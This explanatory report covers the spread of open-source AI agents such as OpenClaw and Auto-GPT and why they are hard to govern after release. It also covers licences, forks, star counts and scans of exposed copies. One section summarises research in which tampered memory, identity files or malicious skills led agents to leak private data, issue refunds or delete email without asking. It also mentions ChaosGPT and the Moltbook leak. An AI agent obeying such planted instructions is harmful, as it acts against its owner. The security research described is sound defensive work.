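# Viral open-source AI agents and the limits of governing them after release

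## What is an open-source AI agent, and why is it hard to govern once released?

An open-source AI agent is a free program with published source code that lets an AI model act on a user's computer and online accounts. The model is a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text to continue the text it is given. On its own, the model only produces text. The agent connects it to tools, which are small programs that search the web, send an email, write a file or run a command, so that its text can trigger actions. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use the programmer Simon Willison's definition that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

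The best-known example is OpenClaw. According to the timeline in *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger released it on 24 November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot, and it became OpenClaw in January 2026. According to OpenClaw, a non-profit foundation now develops it. In May 2026 the project had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Stars are users' bookmarks, so they measure attention rather than use.

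Each OpenClaw user runs a separate copy on a machine they own or rent, which is known as self-hosting. Nobody can change or withdraw the software for everyone at once, as the owner of a service such as ChatGPT can. Governance after the fact, meaning any attempt to limit harm once such software has spread, has to work through the people and businesses that users still depend on.

### One task, step by step

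OpenClaw is a harness, the software that supplies a model with context, runs the tools and stores a memory. It contains no model itself. All Things Open's article *OpenClaw* describes the model as an interchangeable module and lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Llama among the options. Switching models is easy because OpenClaw has a separate adapter for each provider, as *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) explains, and the rest of the program stays largely the same.

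A user can access a proprietary model through an API, a paid connection through which software sends requests to a model on a company's servers. With an open-weights model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an experiment with OpenClaw agents on Discord chat servers, used one of each kind, Anthropic's proprietary Claude Opus and the open-weights Kimi K2.5.

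Pirch and colleagues trace how a system of this type handles a simple request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. Suppose the user sends the request from a phone by WhatsApp. The message first passes through Meta's WhatsApp servers. OpenClaw receives it because the user has linked OpenClaw to their WhatsApp account with the same feature that links a laptop's browser, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes. The work then moves to the user's machine, which may be a laptop, an old desktop or a small rented server. The gateway, the part of OpenClaw that handles incoming messages, checks whether the sender has permission to use the agent.

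The harness then assembles the context, which consists of the conversation so far, stored notes about the user (such as a home city), and descriptions of the available tools and skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, for carrying out a task. The model reads the description and chooses tools as it goes, rather than the harness executing the skill like a program, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different circumstances. Users write skills themselves or install them from a public catalogue called a registry, such as OpenClaw's ClawHub.

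The harness then sends this text to the model. If the model is reached through an API, the text goes to the provider's servers under a particular account, and the provider can refuse it. No outside party is involved when the user runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

The model returns a structured request for one tool with particular arguments, here a query to a weather service. The harness parses the request and runs the tool, which sends the query from the user's machine. The harness then adds the weather data to the running list of messages and sends the list to the model again. The model's second request is to write the rows into a spreadsheet file. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous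 Agents* that an OpenClaw agent has the same access to the disk as its user, with no rigorous isolation.

The gateway then sends a reply back through WhatsApp. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* lists persistence as the last stage, in which the harness saves a record of the exchange on the user's machine, where later tasks can use it.

Running an agent involves people other than the user at several points, and at each point they may be able to change what the software does or who can use it. Some take part in the task itself. Others were involved earlier, when the user downloaded the code, updates and skills.

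| Holder of the lever | Part in the weather task | What the holder could do | What a user could turn to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Computes each next step, if the user relies on an API | Refuse requests or close accounts | Another provider, or open weights |
| Chat service | Carries the message and the reply | Block the account or the link | One of some twenty other services, or OpenClaw's own chat page |
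| Server host | Rents out the machine, if the user does not own one | Suspend the server | Another host, or a computer at home |
| Site acted on | Supplies the forecast | Block or slow automated visits | Another site |
| Code host | Supplied the download | Remove the repository | Copies held elsewhere |
| Maintainers | Wrote the code and its updates | Fix flaws, change default settings | An older version, a modified copy or a rival agent |
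| Registry | Supplied any extra skills | Screen uploads, delete skills | Another registry, or home-made skills |

A determined user can do without a model provider, server host or chat service by running an open-weights model on a home computer and typing into OpenClaw's own chat page. Only the weather site could then interfere during the task. It is unclear how many users would pay for the hardware and go to this trouble.

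### What the licence gives away

OpenClaw, Steinberger's project, carries the MIT licence, according to its *Credits* page. The full text, on the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* page, is 171 words long. Anyone who obtains a copy of the software may, free of charge and "without restriction", use, change, publish, pass on and sell it, as long as every copy keeps the copyright notice and the permission text. The rest of the licence disclaims warranties and liability. In *The MIT License, Line by Line*, the lawyer Mitchell (2016) reads the grant as a promise to the public not to sue.

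That promise does not depend on what the user does with the software. A variant known as the JSON licence adds that people shall use the software for good and not for evil, which Mitchell treats as a bad joke on the lawyers. The standard text has no such condition, so the copyright holders have little basis for a copyright claim against someone who uses OpenClaw for fraud, as long as the notice stays in place.

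An agent's owner can release new versions under new terms. But Mitchell (2023), in *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”*, points out that this leaves the terms of old releases unchanged, and that when a company tries it, other developers regularly continue from the last free version. An owner can also add a second licence to an old release, but each user can then choose between the two.

Revoking permission already granted is harder. A licensor can generally revoke a licence at will, but open-source licences are nearly always granted through contracts, and a licensor cannot withdraw what a contract grants simply by choosing to. Some licences, such as Apache 2.0, include the word "irrevocable". The MIT licence does not mention revocation, but Mitchell and the colleagues Mitchell has discussed it with think revocation is probably hard or even practically impossible, partly because nobody could track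 down all the copies. Smith (2025), in *License Review Submission*, takes the same view where people have already received software under earlier terms. The question is not quite settled. Mitchell wonders whether revocation has become more practical than lawyers assume, because downloads are concentrated in a few package repositories, and whether some large company will one day send a revocation notice just to delay a competitor.

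Copies are a separate obstacle. On GitHub, a fork is an independent copy of a repository that the fork's owner can change and distribute. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, named after the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, disabling a repository does not automatically disable its forks, because they belong to other people. A copyright owner who wants the forks removed must list them. For a network of more than a hundred forks, the owner may instead swear that all or most of them infringe to the same extent, and GitHub may then disable the whole network. Mass removal is therefore possible, but it requires a claim of copyright infringement, and the MIT licence allows this copying.

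The maintainers would achieve little more by deleting the repository. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, written for its Enterprise Server product, the oldest active public fork replaces a deleted public repository, and the other forks attach to it. legost.in's *OpenClaw*, a third-party copy of GitHub's figures, listed 78,891 OpenClaw forks on 7 June 2026. Many of those are surely idle, but the figure excludes copies on private disks.

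Pressure to remove a program can even lead people to make more copies of it. In October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the Recording Industry Association of America. Within days hundreds of new forks and copies appeared, some of them on GitHub, according to a TorrentFreak report quoted in Slashdot's *RIAA's YouTube-DL Takedown Ticks Off Developers and GitHub's CEO*. GitHub's chief executive offered to help restore the original.

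An unmaintained copy loses value as model providers change their APIs and researchers find new flaws. But the licence lets anyone take over the maintenance, and developers have built alternatives. Pirch and colleagues sort the field into full-featured agents like OpenClaw, security-focused ones such as IronClaw, deliberately small ones such as Nanobot, and wrappers such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a protected environment.

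### Why control comes late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

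OpenClaw went through both phases within months. *ASTELD* dates the project's peak popularity to 30 January 2026 and the densest burst of security disclosures to 18–21 March. *ASTELD* concedes that the burst may reflect researchers' attention to a famous project as much as any failure by its maintainers. That explanation would fit Collingridge's argument well, since it would mean that people look hardest for harm in things that have already spread.

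Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling say include keeping several technical options open and making technology more tolerant of error. They also note that a system of many small units leaves more room for manoeuvre than one that relies on a few very large ones. Open-source agents fit this advice only partly. Any user can stop using an agent at any time, but because the system consists of many small units, no one can correct the rest from a central place.

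A related idea is the "pacing problem", the subtitle of the book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University and one of the book's editors, defines it in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) as a fast-developing technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. His example is nanotechnology, which still had no specific law in the United States about fifteen years after experts had insisted that only binding law could govern it. Faster legislation would ease the pacing problem, but it would help less with a permissively licensed agent, because even a law passed a week after release would come after people had made copies that nobody can recall.

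Marchant favours soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts cannot directly enforce, but its record is mixed. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez catalogued 634 such programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

### When a lever works

One success Marchant cites is stem-cell research, where researchers who want to publish in the top journals must show that they follow agreed standards. This works because researchers need those journals, editors were willing to insist on the standards, and researchers who are turned away have nowhere as good to publish. Similarly, a point of control over software works only if users depend on it, law or persuasion can reach whoever holds it, and the alternatives are poor.

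Simple accounting puts the conditions together:

**share of use stopped = share dependent × share of holders complying × (1 − share of users who switch)**

The first term is the share of all use that passes through the lever. The second is the share of that use controlled by holders who comply with the restriction, so a large provider counts for more than a small one. The third removes the users who find another route. For a security fix or a new default setting, "stopped" means "changed".

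Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of an agent's use relies on commercial APIs, that providers serving 90% of this use agree to block the agent, and that 60% of the blocked users switch to another model. The block then stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.288, or about 29% of use. If all the providers agreed to block the agent and the switching rate stayed the same, this would rise only to 32%. If substitutes were so poor that 10% of users switched, the original block would stop about 65%.

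In practice the terms are linked. A single provider that refuses to comply lowers the second term a little, but it also raises switching by giving everyone the other providers have blocked an easy place to go. A block can also look more effective in its first month than in its sixth, since a user may need weeks to set up a substitute.

The formula also measures use rather than harm. Criminals have a stronger reason to switch than careful hobbyists do, so a block that stops 29% of use may stop much less than 29% of the fraud. Accidents are different because a user who never touches the settings may unknowingly leave an agent open to strangers, and a safer default in the next update would reach that user without giving them a reason to switch.

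## How did Auto-GPT and OpenClaw spread so quickly?

### The boom of 2023

Auto-GPT, another open-source agent, went viral before OpenClaw. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released it under the MIT licence on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched its GPT-4 model. Users gave the agent a name, a role and a main objective with up to five sub-goals. Auto-GPT used the model to break the objective into smaller tasks, then worked through them by searching the web and handling files, without waiting for further instructions. It became the top trending repository on GitHub and passed 100,000 stars before the end of April.

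BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima published at about the same time, was a short Python script that kept a to-do list. One request to the model carried out the top task, another proposed new tasks based on the result, and another reordered the list. ChaosGPT was a copy of Auto-GPT whose user told it to destroy humanity and establish global dominance, among other things, which showed that whoever runs a copy chooses its goal. It reportedly researched nuclear weapons and posted disparaging tweets about humankind, but nothing came of it.

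Most people who tried Auto-GPT found that it didn't work very well. It often got stuck repeating the same subtask, which developers blamed on its poor memory of what it had already done. It also relied on its own earlier output, so one invented fact could make all the later steps wrong. When Will Knight of *Wired* asked it to find a public figure's email address, it could not do so accurately.

It was also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents for every 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) sent to it and 6 cents for every 1,000 it returned. If each step of a task sent 7,000 tokens and got 1,000 back, a step would cost 27 cents and a fifty-step task $13.50, even if the agent spent most of those steps repeating itself. People soon abandoned the agent, according to a commentary on OpenClaw from the technical publisher O'Reilly.

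The Auto-GPT craze ended because of weak models and high prices, without any ban or takedown. Auto-GPT stayed free to download, and its parent company raised $12 million that October. At the time, OpenAI could have stopped most use of Auto-GPT by refusing its requests, because it ran on OpenAI's models through a paid account. OpenClaw's users, by contrast, can switch providers.

### OpenClaw's first year

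Steinberger's project began on 24 November 2025 as a repository called Warelay, short for WhatsApp Relay. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, shows that the first commit, or saved change, was a copy of the MIT licence. The project was CLAWDIS for most of December and became Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. (The *ASTELD* timeline uses this later name for the November release.)

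The project's assistant was called Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers asked Steinberger to reconsider the name. On 27 January he renamed the project Moltbot after a 5 a.m. brainstorm on Discord. Three days later, after a trademark search, he gave it its final name, OpenClaw. He wrote in the announcement that the project had more than 100,000 stars and had drawn 2 million visitors in a single week. A trademark covers only the name, and the software kept spreading after the changes.

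In the same week, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which grew to more than 1.5 million agent accounts and soon suffered a data leak. The agents were apparently chatting among themselves, which brought a lot of publicity to OpenClaw, the software many of them ran on. At its peak, OpenClaw gained 25,000 stars in one day, according to O'Reilly. It's hard to say how much of this was due to Moltbook, since the renamings and a wave of press coverage came at the same time.

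By February, Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server and had heard from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg (Fortune, 2026). He chose to join OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the hire on 15 February and said a foundation would hold OpenClaw as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

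That foundation was running by the summer. In OpenClaw's announcement, the founders describe it as a US non-profit with its first full-time staff, and name the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. Volunteers had run the project until then, and Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes them trying to keep up with its technical and logistical demands. The foundation gives regulators and courts an organisation to contact, but it cannot recall existing copies.

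Version 2.0 followed on 30 August. The team had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days, and then went nearly seven weeks without one. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, attributes the gap to a growing team whose work had outgrown the code and the release process. The new version contained contributions from 933 people and about half of all proposed changes the project had ever accepted. Its main aim was easier installation. The installer looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models already on the computer and starts from those.

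### Why it caught on

Hardly anything in OpenClaw was technically new. O'Reilly lists its parts as persistent memory, scheduled jobs, plug-ins and connections to chat apps, all of which programmers had used for years. But the models had improved a great deal since Auto-GPT. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the same day as Steinberger's first commit. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls it as the first model that generally got things right by default in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

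Small gains in reliability matter a lot for agents because errors accumulate over a long task. If a task has twenty steps that must all succeed, and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. Newer models can also detect a failed step and try something else, which further improves their chances of finishing.

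Better models explain why the boom came in 2026 rather than 2023, but not why people picked OpenClaw, since every competing agent could use the same models. Observers usually point to its design:

- **Chat apps.** Users could text the agent on WhatsApp or Telegram, so they had no new program to learn. It could also act without a prompt, for example by checking email at six each morning and drafting replies before its owner woke up.
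- **Local control.** The agent ran on the user's own machine, even if the model did not, and kept its memory in plain text files that the user could open and edit. The default set, listed in *Agents Unleashed*, includes USER.md for facts about the user and SOUL.md for rules about the agent's behaviour.
- **Skills.** Users shared thousands of skills through ClawHub, and an agent could write new ones for itself. Each skill made OpenClaw more useful to everyone else, and also gave attackers another way in.
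- **The licence.** Companies could build on the code without asking. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with Nvidia's open models in one command, and Microsoft built its Scout agents on OpenClaw's technology.

These judgements were made after the event, and the features all arrived together, so nobody can say with much confidence which mattered most. Some evidence suggests that people valued having their own machine for the agent. Willison reports that Mac minis, Apple's small desktop computers, started to sell out around Silicon Valley because people were buying them to run agents like OpenClaw, which is a much stronger sign of interest than starring a repository.

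### China's installers and platforms

Early versions of OpenClaw suited programmers but were difficult for almost everyone else. Users had to choose a model, a chat channel, plug-ins and a way of running the gateway, and the Chinese technology outlet ifanr observed that each added choice gave newcomers another setting to understand. In China, where people nicknamed the program "the lobster" and spoke of raising one, the difficulty led some people to charge for installing it.

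Large companies offered to spare users the work of setting up OpenClaw. By March 2026 Tencent and Z.ai had announced services based on it, and developers had adapted it to DeepSeek's models and to Chinese messaging apps. Investors looked for other companies that might profit from what they called the "lobster trade". Meanwhile, China's central government was restricting OpenClaw in state agencies and banks. Tencent later assigned full-time maintainers to work on the project's security and stability and on ClawHub.

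Paid installers and hosted services both bring in people who could not have set up the software themselves. An installer leaves an independent copy on the customer's machine, possibly with settings the customer doesn't understand. But a company that hosts the agent controls the server and the accounts, so it can apply a fix to all its customers at once, and a government can order it to do so. As more users move to hosted versions, OpenClaw becomes easier to govern, though those who most want to avoid control can still run their own copies.

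### How fast it grew

Dated star counts make it possible to estimate the growth rate. The project had 196,000 stars on 15 February, as Willison (2026) recorded, and an archived copy of its page shows 247,000 on 2 March. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* gives about 388,000 for 26 August. ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Medium post, has roughly 389,000 on 8 September. The average daily growth between two counts is:

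**daily growth = (later count ÷ earlier count)^(1 ÷ number of days) − 1**

For the second half of February this gives (247,000 ÷ 196,000)^(1/15) − 1, or about 1.5% a day.

| Period in 2026 | Stars at start | Stars at end | Days | Average gain per day | Daily growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 15 February | just over 100,000 | 196,000 | 16 | about 6,000 | about 4% |
| 15 February to 2 March | 196,000 | 247,000 | 15 | 3,400 | about 1.5% |
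| 2 March to 26 August | 247,000 | 388,000 | 177 | about 800 | about 0.3% |
| 26 August to 8 September | 388,000 | 389,000 | 13 | about 80 | about 0.02% |

The last row is approximate because both counts are rounded, but growth had clearly almost stopped. Growth had already slowed during the long period before that. OpenClaw had more than 360,000 stars by May, so most of the gain since March came in the first few months.

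By these figures, OpenClaw had half of its late-August stars by mid-February, within twelve weeks of the first commit. A government that began drafting rules when the project became famous at the end of January would have had about two weeks before the project reached that point.

### Why nobody knows how many people use it

GitHub stars measure attention rather than use. People rarely remove a star when they lose interest, so the total can keep rising while use falls. The count also leaves out people who use the software without visiting GitHub, particularly through a hosted service.

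Contributing to a project takes more effort than starring it. According to The AI Corner, Steinberger said that in eight months more than 18,000 people had opened an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and that almost 3,000 had changes in the repository. The 18,000 figure is less than 5% of the number of stars. Contributor figures are imperfect too. In GitHub's interview, maintainers described people using automated systems to open hundreds of pull requests at once. Some copied other people's pull requests to build a reputation, because the project awarded badges for accepted changes.

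Direct figures for use are scarcer, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million in one week, January 2026 | Visitors, according to Steinberger | A visitor may never install the program |
| 4.5 million a week, mid-2026 | "New claws", according to the foundation | The foundation gave no definition or method |
| 135,000 | Copies that security researchers found exposed on the internet | Omits copies that strangers cannot reach |

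The foundation's figure is the largest and the hardest to believe as a count of people. At that rate, OpenClaw would gain 45 million users in ten weeks. For comparison, Meta's Muse, a free personal agent, drew just over 500,000 users in its first week and topped Apple's App Store, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Decoder. OpenClaw was much harder to install, so it seems unlikely that it was adding nine times as many people every week. "New claws" may include repeat installations, automated tests or several agents belonging to one person.

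The exposed copies are better evidence that people were running the software, because researchers found them by looking for live systems. But we can't estimate the total from them without knowing what share of all copies is exposed. Meta can count Muse's users because they all connect to its service, whereas self-hosted copies of OpenClaw have no common operator who could count them. This makes the effect of a restriction hard to judge. A model provider might know how many OpenClaw accounts it had closed, but not what fraction of all use they represented or how many of their owners had switched to something else.

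### Copies and rivals

OpenClaw's design has proved easy to reproduce. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists OpenClaw and thirty similar projects. Eight are written in Rust, seven in Python and others in Go, C, Zig and Crystal, while OpenClaw is mainly in TypeScript. The list includes PicoClaw, which runs on older phones, and MimiClaw, which runs on the kind of small chip found in household gadgets. Willison noted that by May people were using "claw" as a general word for a personal agent.

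NanoClaw and ZeroClaw show how much the copies can differ from the original. NanoClaw runs its agent inside a container, which limits the files and programs the agent can reach. ZeroClaw is a lightweight system written in Rust, with core components that can be swapped. Some of the thirty projects may owe little to OpenClaw, since Li and colleagues grouped them by similarity rather than descent. But even a developer who imitates OpenClaw can rewrite it in another language without copying its code. Copyright doesn't protect the general idea of an agent that answers texts and remembers things, so even a stricter licence would have done little to stop these projects.

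Meta's Muse is the clearest case of a large company borrowing OpenClaw's design. Users noticed that Muse had the same file names as OpenClaw and a nearly identical SOUL.md. Nat Friedman, head of product at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, said the team built Muse from scratch but took heavy inspiration from OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), which cites a TechCrunch report. He said Steinberger had got those parts "exactly right".

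OpenClaw's strongest open-source rival is Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research. It also has an MIT licence and runs on the user's own machine or server, and it writes new skills for itself after complex tasks. According to ClawBeat, it grew from 6,000 to 243,000 stars in the six months to early September, an average of about 2% a day. OpenClaw averaged about 0.3% a day over roughly the same period, but from a much higher base.

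By autumn OpenClaw was attracting much less attention. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), which summarises another Medium post, attributes this to security flaws, updates that broke hobbyists' setups and the cost of constant requests to a model. Cost had also driven people away from Auto-GPT, but OpenClaw's users had working substitutes to move to. OpenClaw's developers were still publishing releases in October, and its chief architect was seeking business customers around the project's first anniversary in November.

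A ranking of personal agents by memory, security and cost, dated 21 November 2026, put Hermes Agent first and OpenClaw second (Le Fil IA, *Meilleurs agents IA personnels en 2026*, 2026). Company products came next, including Google's Gemini Spark, OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, followed by security-minded open-source projects such as NanoClaw. The ranking reflects its compilers' opinion, not the number of users, but it shows where people could go if OpenClaw became unavailable. Those who moved to Gemini Spark or Muse would depend on a service that Google or Meta can change or switch off, while those who moved to Hermes Agent would again have a self-hosted copy under the MIT licence, so restricting OpenClaw would have achieved almost nothing in their case.

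## What harm came with OpenClaw's spread, and how reliable are the counts?

Press coverage of OpenClaw's dangers often failed to distinguish between exposure, demonstrated weakness and confirmed harm. An exposed instance is a running copy that strangers can reach over the internet. A demonstrated weakness is one that researchers have successfully exploited, usually on their own machines. Confirmed harm means something bad happened to a real person, such as data theft or an agent acting against its owner's wishes. An exposed copy with a known weakness may never be attacked, so a large count of exposed copies is poor evidence of how many people were harmed.

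### Counting exposed copies

OpenClaw's gateway has a control panel, a web page from which the user can run the agent. Scanning companies look for these panels by sending requests to addresses across the internet and checking which replies look like OpenClaw's. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a search on 31 January 2026 that found 21,639 panels, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Most required a token, a kind of long password, so finding a panel was usually not enough to use it.

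On 9 February the security-rating firm SecurityScorecard reported panels at 28,663 internet addresses, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It flagged 12,812 installations as vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 installations at those addresses. The firm's live count soon passed 135,000, according to the news story *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

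The figure of 500,000 comes from an interview at the RSAC 2026 security conference. According to Claw Times, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up OpenClaw on Censys during the interview and read out "almost half a million", more than double the 230,000 of a week earlier. CyberDesserts' blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) also used Censys data, but its query on 31 March returned 63,070. The latest figure, from October, is just over 54,000 panels. It comes from *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), ClawBeat's AI-written summary of an Axios report on Censys data.

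| Date in 2026 | Count | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Panels with one of two older names in the page title |
| 9 February | 28,663 | SecurityScorecard, in SiliconANGLE | Internet addresses |
| February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | Installations at those addresses |
| February | over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's live dashboard | Installations |
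| March | almost 500,000 | Maor, in Claw Times | Results of an unspecified Censys search |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, with Censys data | Copies identified as OpenClaw in very recent scans |
| October | over 54,000 | Censys, in ClawBeat | Control panels |

Much of the variation comes from method. One address can host several installations, and a rented server can change its address, so counting addresses gives a different total from counting installations. Searches also identify the software in different ways. In SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype*, a search by page title found 24,034 copies, and a later search by the panel's claw-shaped icon found 40,214. The firm changed its method between the two searches but presents the difference as growth during a day of research. Censys's January search covered only the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it missed any panel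 that already had the name OpenClaw.

Ordinary growth or decline can't easily explain an eightfold gap between two searches of the same company's data made only days or weeks apart. Maor probably used a broader search. For example, a search for every machine that answers on port 18789, the numbered channel OpenClaw normally uses, would also pick up other programs. The 63,070 figure is more credible because CyberDesserts published its query, which anyone with access to Censys can check.

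Some of SecurityScorecard's figures conflict. Its report gives 42,900 unique addresses in the summary, but later says that removing duplicates from more than 40,000 icon matches left 4,574 unique addresses. Its breakdown of those 4,574 by hosting company adds up to more than 7,000. The page mixes figures from different times and methods, which may explain some of the discrepancies.

The firm's figures on past breaches are even harder to interpret. Early coverage linked 549 exposed copies to previous breaches. The firm's page later gave 53,300, which is more than the number of addresses in its own summary. According to the page, a match means the organisation hosting the machine has appeared in records of past breaches. A large cloud company could easily appear in such records for reasons unrelated to OpenClaw.

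Some apparent copies may be decoys, which security researchers set up to attract and record attacks. SecurityScorecard says none of the copies it found are decoys but doesn't explain how it ruled them out. Decoys are common enough to matter, since *Gotta catch 'em all* (2021) detected 21,855 on the internet, though they imitated other kinds of system. At least one decoy now imitates OpenClaw. James Brine's *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) lists 994 contacts with it on 3 June, which came from eight sources and were all generic probes except one. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which also runs decoys, recorded 52 requests mentioning OpenClaw or other AI tools in about five weeks of spring. These records are weak evidence against mass attacks, because a few decoys receive only a small part of internet traffic.

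Scans also miss many real copies because they normally can't detect a computer behind a home router, or a panel that its owner reaches through a private tunnel. This partly explains why so many of the copies they find are on rented servers. CyberDesserts placed about half of the March total on the networks of the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

It's therefore difficult to tell whether exposure rose or fell. CyberDesserts compared SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with the March figure and concluded that patches and public warnings had cut exposure by 53% in six weeks. But compared with Censys's own January figure of 21,639, exposure had almost tripled by March. In both comparisons, the two figures come from different methods. The October figure at least suggests that exposure didn't keep growing after March, even though OpenClaw's star count rose by more than half between March and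 late August. Some owners may have closed the port or stopped using the agent.

The two scanning firms also disagree about why people exposed their copies. SecurityScorecard reports that OpenClaw accepted connections from every network by default, while Censys reports that it accepted them only from the user's own machine and that the documentation recommended an encrypted connection for remote use. Both could be right if the default varied by installation method. The maintainers could prevent most new exposure with one change if the default caused it, but if instructions from hosting companies or tutorial writers were the cause, each would have to correct its own.

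### What researchers made the agent do

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested what happens when an attacker tampers with the files an agent keeps between conversations. They ran one copy of OpenClaw on a Mac mini and connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and a folder of files. The researchers owned all the accounts, and Stripe was in test mode, so no real money moved.

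The researchers designed 12 scenarios with a harmful outcome. In six, the agent would leak private data, such as a passport scan or medical notes. In the other six, it would do something hard to undo, such as refunding customers or permanently deleting email. The researchers tested each of four models on 12 cases without tampering and 76 with it, running every case five times.

The tampering took three forms. A false entry in the agent's memory could make an unusual payment look routine. A change to the files describing the agent and its owner could make a stranger's address look trustworthy. A malicious skill could contain harmful instructions or code. In most cases the researchers planted the material in one conversation and triggered it with a request in another. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

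| What the attacker altered | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's design rather than in any particular model, but their results for skills suggest that both matter. Attacks using text that the model had to read succeeded in 75% of runs with Sonnet 4.5 but only 3.3% with Opus 4.6. Attacks using code that the computer could run without the model reading it succeeded every time with both models. A better model can reject a bad instruction it reads, but it has no chance to reject code that bypasses it.

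Defences worked better against some attacks than others. The best one, a safety checklist that Sonnet 4.5 had to follow before acting, cut the attack success rate to 17.5% for false memories and 9.2% for altered identity files, but only to 63.8% for skills. The researchers also told the agents to wait for their owner's approval before changing their own memory or identity files. This cut the share of harmful changes that went through from 87% to 5%, but it also cut the share of legitimate ones from 100% to about 6%. An agent with that protection could hardly learn anything about its owner, even though memory was one of the features that had attracted people to OpenClaw.

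These percentages don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to suffer an attack. The researchers sent the tampering messages to the agent themselves over Telegram and assumed every malicious skill was already installed. A real attacker would first have to reach the agent or persuade its owner to install something. People experienced in attacking OpenClaw also wrote the test cases by hand. Newer models may do better than the four tested, at least against attacks they can read. On the other hand, the researchers never combined different forms of tampering, and they expect that doing so would make attacks more effective.

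### What happened to real people

The Moltbook leak affected the most people. Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code the site sent to every browser. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, such a key is normally harmless because rules in the database limit what its holder can see. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read and change everything in the database.

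The database contained 1.5 million tokens, each giving full control of one agent's Moltbook account. It also held 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, and some of the messages included the agents' owners' OpenAI keys. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the site closed the last hole just over three hours later. Wiz deleted the data it had seen. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault. The leak was a serious loss of privacy, but Wiz reports no criminal use of the data, and no theft of money or criminal takeover of accounts has been confirmed.

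Moltbook's user figures were misleading, since only about 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple script, and humans could post while pretending to be agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

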